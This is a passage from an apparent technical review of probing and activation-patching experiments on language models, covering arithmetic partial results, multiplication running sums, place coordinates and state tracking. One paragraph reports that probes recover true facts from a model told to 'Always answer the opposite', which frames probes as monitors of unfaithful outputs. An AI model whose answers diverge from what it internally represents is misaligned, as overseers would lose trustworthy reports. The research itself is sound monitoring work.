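The probe's 50.5% accuracy for B is well above the roughly 20% it would get by always guessing the most common value, but it is too low to show that the model has computed B. Merin (2026) repeated the experiment in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* to find out what the probe was reading.

Merin first showed that a failed probe is weak evidence that a value is absent. In four language models, an ordinary probe at the last token of a word problem identified a digit from the question with only 12% to 27% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. Merin then made ten versions of each problem that differed only in this digit and subtracted their average activation from each, which removed everything the versions had in common. A probe on what remained had an average accuracy of 79% to 88% in three of the models and more in the fourth. The activations had contained the digit, but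 larger differences between problems had hidden it from the ordinary probe. Probes could read even an irrelevant colour word, so a successful probe for a computed value may only be reading copies of the inputs.

For the problems with A and B, Merin used a shorter format in which the model writes only "B = 5, A = 6". Merin replaced parts of the activation at the end of the equation B = 2 + 3 with the corresponding parts from a problem with a different value of B, and counted how often the model then wrote that value.

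| Replaced part | Other B written |
|---|---|
| Whole activation | 96% |
| Directions for the copied digit | 96% |
| Directions for B, without those for the digit | 2% |

The token at that position is the 3, and the model apparently takes it from there and adds it later. An experimenter who replaced the directions for B without removing the copy would have changed B in 30% of pairs and might have concluded that the model had already computed B.

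Merin also tested the model without written steps, where it has to get from the question to A on its own. Merin used pairs of problems with the same answer but different values of B, and replaced all activations at every layer in the five tokens between B's equation and the last token before the answer. If those tokens carried B forward, the model should combine one problem's B with the other problem's remaining number. It did so in at most 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the digit that differed between the two equations had this effect in 88% to 90% of pairs.

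In pairs with different answers, the same replacement produced the other problem's answer about 8% of the time, and most of this effect came from the equals sign just before the answer. So the model may carry a weak early version of the answer, but it doesn't seem to carry B by itself. A probe could still read B with up to 58% accuracy at the last token of the question, although replacing the whole activation there didn't change the answer.

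The method can find unwritten partial results when a model does use them. Merin had the same model complete sentences of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model never names the country. Replacing the directions for the country at the city's name with those for another country changed the answer to that other country's capital in 79% of pairs. At the last token, a simple readout identified the country with at least 92% accuracy from layer 12 on, but the same replacement there had no effect.

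Working backwards from the answer was harder to rule out. In Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers several times, Merin looked for a + b in word problems with the answer a + b − c. Just before the last digit of the answer, the activations contained a weak signal for the sum, which changed to a − b when the wording of the problem did. But a + b also equals the answer plus c, and no choice of probe labels can separate the two. Editing the signal changed the answer in 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions, so it remains unclear whether the model uses the signal.

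### Moving an activation out of the written reasoning

Another test is to transplant an activation from a chain of thought into a run where the model must answer directly. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) did this with school mathematics problems in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with written reasoning and 8.7% without. For 99.5% of the problems, including most of those where the written reasoning had gone wrong, at least one transplanted activation led to the right answer.

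That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a typical problem offers more than two thousand combinations of token and layer, and only one has to work. When the researchers replaced the successful activations with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still worked. Unexpectedly, transplants from verbs worked 41.8% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the results of calculations, and early tokens did better than late ones. After a transplant from a verb, the model often wrote out the steps after all, so such an activation may contain no partial result and only make the model start calculating.

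In November 2026, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* extended the method to 25 tasks and trained linear probes to predict which transplants would work. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for a Qwen model. They reached only about 0.6 on the control mentioned earlier, which assigns a random label to each position in the chain. A second control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate. On this control, they reached 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen.

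The real probes therefore detect more than position. But the shuffling also mixes labels between questions, so a probe could beat both controls by detecting only which questions are easy, since many transplants succeed on those, and not how far the calculation has progressed. Shuffling labels within each question would test for this.

The experimenters then averaged the successful and the failed activations for each question, combined the two averages into a direction, and turned the last activation of the direct prompt towards it. Llama's mean accuracy rose from 46% to 85%. But finding each direction required knowing which transplants gave the correct answer, and averaging the directions over a task's questions removed the whole gain. On the school mathematics problems, the model still wrote an average of 39 tokens, often including the partial results.

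### The running sum in a multiplication

Models can also learn to leave out written steps. Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, compared a Mistral model trained to do this with Qwen2.5-72B, which was only instructed to answer directly. On chains of additions and subtractions, probes at the last token found the first and last values in Qwen but hardly any of those in between. In Mistral, the values became readable in order, each a few layers after the previous one. With five steps, Mistral ran out of layers and solved only 4.8% of the problems, while Qwen solved 65.2%. Yu concluded that Qwen was relying on experience and not calculating step by step, but Merin's results suggest caution, since Qwen may hold the values elsewhere or in a form that the probe missed.

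Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, used the same kind of training to study products of two four-digit numbers. They looked for what they call the running sum. Number the digits of a and b from the right, starting at 0. The running sum for digit k of the product is

ĉₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from digit k − 1

Its last digit is digit k of the product, and the rest is the next carry. For 47 × 38:

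| k | Products of digits | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 × 8 = 56 | 0 | 56 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 × 3 + 4 × 8 = 53 | 5 | 58 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 5 | 17 | 7 |
| 3 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Reading the last column upwards gives 1786. The middle digits of a longer product are the hardest, because they depend on the most pairs of digits and on the carries from all the positions to their right.

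Bai and colleagues trained two small transformers to multiply, each with two layers and four attention heads. They trained the first only on questions and answers. It got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole products, and a 12-layer version did no better. They trained the second on full written calculations at first, then removed eight tokens of the calculation after each pass through the data. By the end, it reached 100% accuracy without writing any steps. A linear probe in the second layer predicted the running sum with a much smaller error in the successful model than in the failed one.

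This comparison is a better control than an untrained network, since both models had learned from the same problems and both produced many correct digits. It doesn't settle what the probe detected, because a weighted sum of the digits predicts their products fairly well. The failed model may simply not have brought all the relevant digits to that position. When Bai and colleagues changed one digit of the question, the middle digits of the failed model's answer didn't change for some of the digits they depend on, whereas the successful model's did.

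The attention patterns help explain how the successful model works. In the first layer, each head attends to one digit of a and one digit of b, and the model stores information about that pair at an earlier token. The second layer retrieves the pairs needed to compute the next output digit. Bai and colleagues describe the stored pairs as partial products, but a head only averages the two digits' vectors, so the multiplication has to happen in a later nonlinear step.

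### Training a model to expose the running sum

Bai and colleagues then attached linear readouts to two heads in the second layer and trained them together with a new model on questions and answers only. The loss was

loss = next-token loss + λ · average of (readout − ĉₖ)²

where λ sets the weight of the second term. This model reached 99% accuracy without ever seeing a written calculation. With ordinary training, the middle digits had never improved beyond a certain point. With the extra term, the model learned the outer digits first and worked its way inwards.

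The multiplication readout sits before the last MLP, which can still turn a running sum of 58 into the digit 8. The jointly trained chess probes, by contrast, sat at the last layer and hardly improved the models' moves.

The experiment is strong evidence that a two-layer transformer can learn to multiply, and that ordinary training had failed to find a solution the model was capable of. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the running sum, because the extra term also trains the attention heads to collect the right digits, and that alone might account for the improvement. One could test whether the model uses the sum by adding 1 to the stored value and checking whether the written digit goes up by 1, then adding 10 and checking whether the digit stays the same.

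The model also can't follow the table row by row. Attention in the second layer can read only what the first layer has stored at earlier tokens, so the model can't use a running sum that forms in the second layer to compute the next one. It has to compute each running sum from the stored pairs instead, perhaps with help from the digits it has already written.

A probe's success on this model doesn't show whether other models form running sums, because this model's training required a readable one. The model trained on progressively shortened calculations is only a little more informative, because its early training texts contained partial products and their totals. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication is difficult because the numbers are written in a single line. When the products of digits are arranged in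 a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring entries, and a model with 321 parameters can multiply. A model with a different input format might therefore not need the quantity that Bai and colleagues probed.

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) tests whether models that write out their multiplication use the partial results they write. In 47 × 38, these are 376 and 1,410. The experimenters replace one of them with a wrong value, say 386 for 376, and let the model continue. If it writes 1,796, it has added the written numbers, and if it still writes 1,786, it has got the product some other way. The experimenters then train linear probes to predict whether a model will use the written partial results, rather than to recover their values.

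## Places and described situations in general language models

A board position or a running sum follows from the input by fixed rules, so an experimenter can calculate the correct label for every activation. But ordinary text omits most facts about the world. The name "Caspian Sea" doesn't include the sea's location, so a model can locate the sea only if it learned the location in training.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether the Llama 2 family of open language models had learned such locations. They ran the names of 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States, and 19,838 in New York City through the models. Linear probes then predicted each place's latitude and longitude from the activation at the last token of its name.

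They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the target that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is a place's true coordinate, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average of the true coordinates. Perfect predictions score 1, and a probe that predicts the average coordinate for every place scores 0. Because R² compares the errors with the spread of the places, the same error lowers the score more in a smaller area. Predictions that are typically 20 km off would score almost 1 for the whole world but below 0 within New York City.

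For world places, the probe on the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, reached 0.91. A nonlinear probe did hardly better, at 0.93.

### What the spelling reveals

In October 2026, Garg measured how much of this a predictor could learn from spelling alone. The predictor received only counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name and trained on the same places as the probes. Some names strongly indicate the location. About a quarter of the names in the world list included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and many names in New York contain a borough or a number. The share of headroom in the table uses the same calculation as for Othello.

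| Places | Spelling, R² | 7B probe, R² | 70B probe, R² | Headroom recovered, 7B and 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70%, 77% |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63%, 75% |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17%, 4% |

The square root of 1 − R² gives the typical error as a fraction of the places' spread. For the world, this error is 0.62 when predicting from spelling and 0.30 when predicting from the 70B model's activations, or about half as large. For New York, the errors are 0.82 and 0.80. The 70B model's R² for New York is within the spelling predictor's 95% confidence interval (0.29 to 0.37), and the 7B model's is below it.

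Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities, partly because the largest model had the greatest relative advantage in New York. Garg points out that larger models may just make better use of spelling cues. Still, the New York result doesn't rule out that Llama 2 encodes information about the city's layout. Conditional probing, with the letter counts as the baseline, would test whether its activations contain location information that the letter counts don't.

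Headroom here mainly measures what the model learned in training, whereas in Othello it measured how much the model had worked out from the moves. This is because a place's name usually identifies it, but a predictor can't learn where it is from other places' names. Garg sets the ceiling at 1 because nobody can estimate it. This makes the recovered shares too low, but a better spelling predictor would reduce them.

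### A map or a list of countries

A linear probe could predict where places are even if the model has no map of them. Gurnee and Tegmark consider a model that has only a separate feature for each country. A probe could give each feature a weight equal to the latitude of the country's centre, and it would then predict that latitude for every place in the country. The model would represent only which country each place is in, and the probe would have learned the latitudes from its training labels.

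Gurnee and Tegmark also trained the probe with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so guessing gives 0.5. For the 70B model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out of training. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to others but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, because features for larger regions could produce the same result. When they left out whole boroughs of New York, the error rose from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from guessing.

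Much simpler representations also contain some geography. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) compared early transformers with Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed vector learned from the words around it. For 3,527 cities, a linear probe on Word2Vec had 50% less error than a probe trained on shuffled locations. The reduction was 36% for GPT-2 and 56% for a large version of BERT. With a nonlinear probe, Word2Vec had the largest reduction, 67%. But errors averaged thousands of kilometres, and Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the limited results to the small size of the models.

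*World Properties without World Models* (2026) notes that Gurnee and Tegmark didn't try fixed word vectors on their own data, and uses such vectors as a control on published probing results. Word vectors are a stricter control than spelling because, like Llama 2, they are trained on text. If they matched the probe's score on Llama 2, the model could still encode where places are, but the score would not be evidence that its layers had organised that information into a map.

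The evidence that Llama 2 uses the coordinates is limited too. Gurnee and Tegmark found neurons whose weights resembled the probes' directions. When they set one date-tracking neuron to different values, the model changed the decade in which it placed a song, a film and a book. For neurons that tracked places, they only set the activation to zero and listed the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. Many of these passages were about climate or had "Europe" as the next word. A stronger test would change a city's represented location and check whether the model's answers change to match. Merin's edits did this for countries, and the model usually named the other country's capital, but it could do so by representing only country membership, without coordinates.

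### Emptying a beaker inside the model

The situation described in a story or a set of instructions keeps changing, unlike the location of a place. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) probed for such changes in BART and T5, two early language models. One dataset describes beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other consists of text adventure games with doors, keys and chests. The researchers further trained each model on these texts before probing it.

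In both models, an encoder processes the entire text before a decoder generates any output, so the activations at "the first beaker has 2 green" can reflect later instructions. A linear probe was trained to predict the beaker's final contents from those activations. The table gives the percentage of beakers, or of game objects and pairs of objects, for which the probe predicted every property correctly.

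| Predictor | Beakers | Game objects |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| Probe on T5 without the further training | 74.1 | 94.3 |
| Probe on a random network | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Assume nothing has changed | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| Most common final state | 32.4 | 81.8 |

T5 evidently learned most of this ability from general text. If we take the best score in the last three rows as the floor, the probe on the fully trained model closed about 30% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score for beakers, and 83% for game objects. Those floors are probably too low, since none of these predictors uses the latest instruction about each object. The probe got every beaker right in only 14.3% of texts.

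Li and colleagues then edited the represented situation. They took two texts that started with the same beaker contents but ended differently, the first by emptying the first beaker and the second by emptying the second beaker. In the first text, they replaced the activations for the second beaker's description with those from the second text. The edited activations should then have represented two empty beakers, a situation neither text described. T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers in 75.4% of cases, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unedited texts. For BART, the share was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

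These edits replaced whole activations, so they didn't depend on what the probe had learned. They are good evidence that the models use information stored at each beaker's description. But that information might be only that an instruction had drained the beaker, rather than that the beaker was empty. Repeating the swap with instructions that drain only part of a beaker would distinguish these possibilities.

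### Who lives where

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, decode whole statements from the activations of a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2. For "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", separate linear probes find the names and the countries. Each name must then be matched to the right country, a task researchers call binding.

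Earlier work had found that an activation for a name or a country is roughly the sum of two vectors, one for the word itself and one for the name-country pair it belongs to. To locate the second vector, Feng and colleagues erased the difference between the pairs, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then calculated which small changes to a name and a country would together restore the right answer. Swapping two people's activations along 50 directions found this way, out of 5,120, was enough to swap the countries in the model's answers. Random directions couldn't do this without also swapping the names or countries themselves.

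The full method matches each country, job or food with the name whose activation is most similar along these directions. Feng and colleagues built it from simple template sentences and tested it on short stories and Spanish translations. They measured the overlap between extracted and true facts as the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.90 for stories and 0.78 for Spanish, while asking the model directly gave 0.98 and 0.78. The method recovered all six facts in 55% of the stories.

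Feng and colleagues also put "Always answer the opposite" before the template texts. The overlap from direct questions fell to 0.49, but the overlap from the probes stayed at 0.99. They take this to mean that the model represents the situation faithfully even when its answers don't. However, the texts still stated every fact, and a model needs the right answer to give its opposite. The result shows that the model kept an accurate record of what it had read, but not that it worked out anything unstated.

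In their test of gender bias, the model had to infer each person's gender. One text gave the countries where a nurse and a chief executive lived, and then the gender of the person in each country. The probes were less biased towards stereotypes than the model's answers but still biased, so part of the error was already present in the binding.

Binding seems to depend on position. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that the directions involved mainly encode the order in which things appear. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, extended this to texts that give several facts about each person, such as a birthplace and a current home. The facts formed a grid in the activations, with one axis for the order of the people and the other for the order of the relations. Shifting an activation along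 an axis moved the model's preference towards the answer in the next cell, while disturbing it along random directions had little or no effect on accuracy.

### No running record of the boxes

Such a grid can store fixed facts, but a model must do more when facts change. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* They used texts about seven boxes in which objects are added, removed or moved. Each text ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". At that last word, linear probes on CodeLlama-13B predicted whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for which box held each object stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing.

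Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant objects once the question is clear, rather than updating a record of all the boxes as it reads. A failed linear probe is weak evidence that information is absent, as the hidden digits in Merin's experiment showed, but Tang and colleagues also found no sign of updated contents at the instructions themselves. The model marks a removed object as one to avoid in answers about any box. From this, the researchers predicted mistakes that they then found in the model's behaviour, and cancelling the mark corrected some of them.

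### An account that locks after three failures

A study posted on a forum in August 2026 tested whether a language model tracks a changing state when no question follows the text. The study gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, about 4,000 invented records of sessions on a login system. Three failed attempts lock the account permanently, and logging out resets the count. The records never name the current state, and the third failure produces the same error message as the first two.

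After each event, a linear probe classified the situation as one of six states: logged in, locked, a broken rule, or logged out with zero, one or two failures. It was right 88.6% of the time. Always guessing the most common state would be right 20% of the time, and a classifier given only the transcript's text was right 76.9% of the time, so the probe made about half as many errors as the text classifier.

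The experimenters also isolated the cases in which the same events in another order would lead to a different state, such as a login and a logout. No method that ignores order can exceed 60.4% on these cases, and the probe scored 80.8%. The activations therefore reflect order, but the model need not have followed every step to achieve this. The latest login or logout often determines the state, so a predictor given only that event would be a better baseline.

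The probe failed where the state depended on counting. When the order mattered and the probe had to distinguish only between two failures and a locked account, it was right 50.8% of the time, and no layer gave meaningfully better results. Stating the rules at the start raised this only to 56%. The probe predicted "locked" more often as more uneventful turns followed the last failed attempt. Its accuracy on accounts with two failures fell from 82% right after a failed attempt to 10% after five to eight uneventful turns.

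An error like this may mean that the model holds a definite but wrong count, which the probe reads correctly, or that the model holds no count for the probe to read. The probe's confidence doesn't distinguish the two cases, since it ranged from 79% to 93% on the errors. The experimenters therefore trained two new probes on separate halves of the training sessions and compared their answers wherever the original probe had been wrong. If the activations held a definite wrong state, both new probes should recover it. They agreed in only 34% of cases, and in no more than 62% for any pair of states that the original probe had confused. The experimenters conclude that the model had kept no count.

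Disagreement suggests that the errors depended on which sessions a probe had trained on, but it could also result from a weak signal, since each new probe had half the data. Agreement would be ambiguous too, because both probes could learn the same misleading cue. One such cue might be the number of uneventful turns, which is misleading because a locked account stays locked however long the session continues. The low agreement is also hard to reconcile with the drift towards "locked", which two probes should often share.

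The model read these sessions but never had to act on them. If it works like the one that Tang and colleagues studied, it may count the failures only when a question requires it. The experimenters planned to tempt the model into breaking the rules but never ran that test. Asking it at the same points whether another login attempt is allowed would show whether it can still get the count from the transcript.
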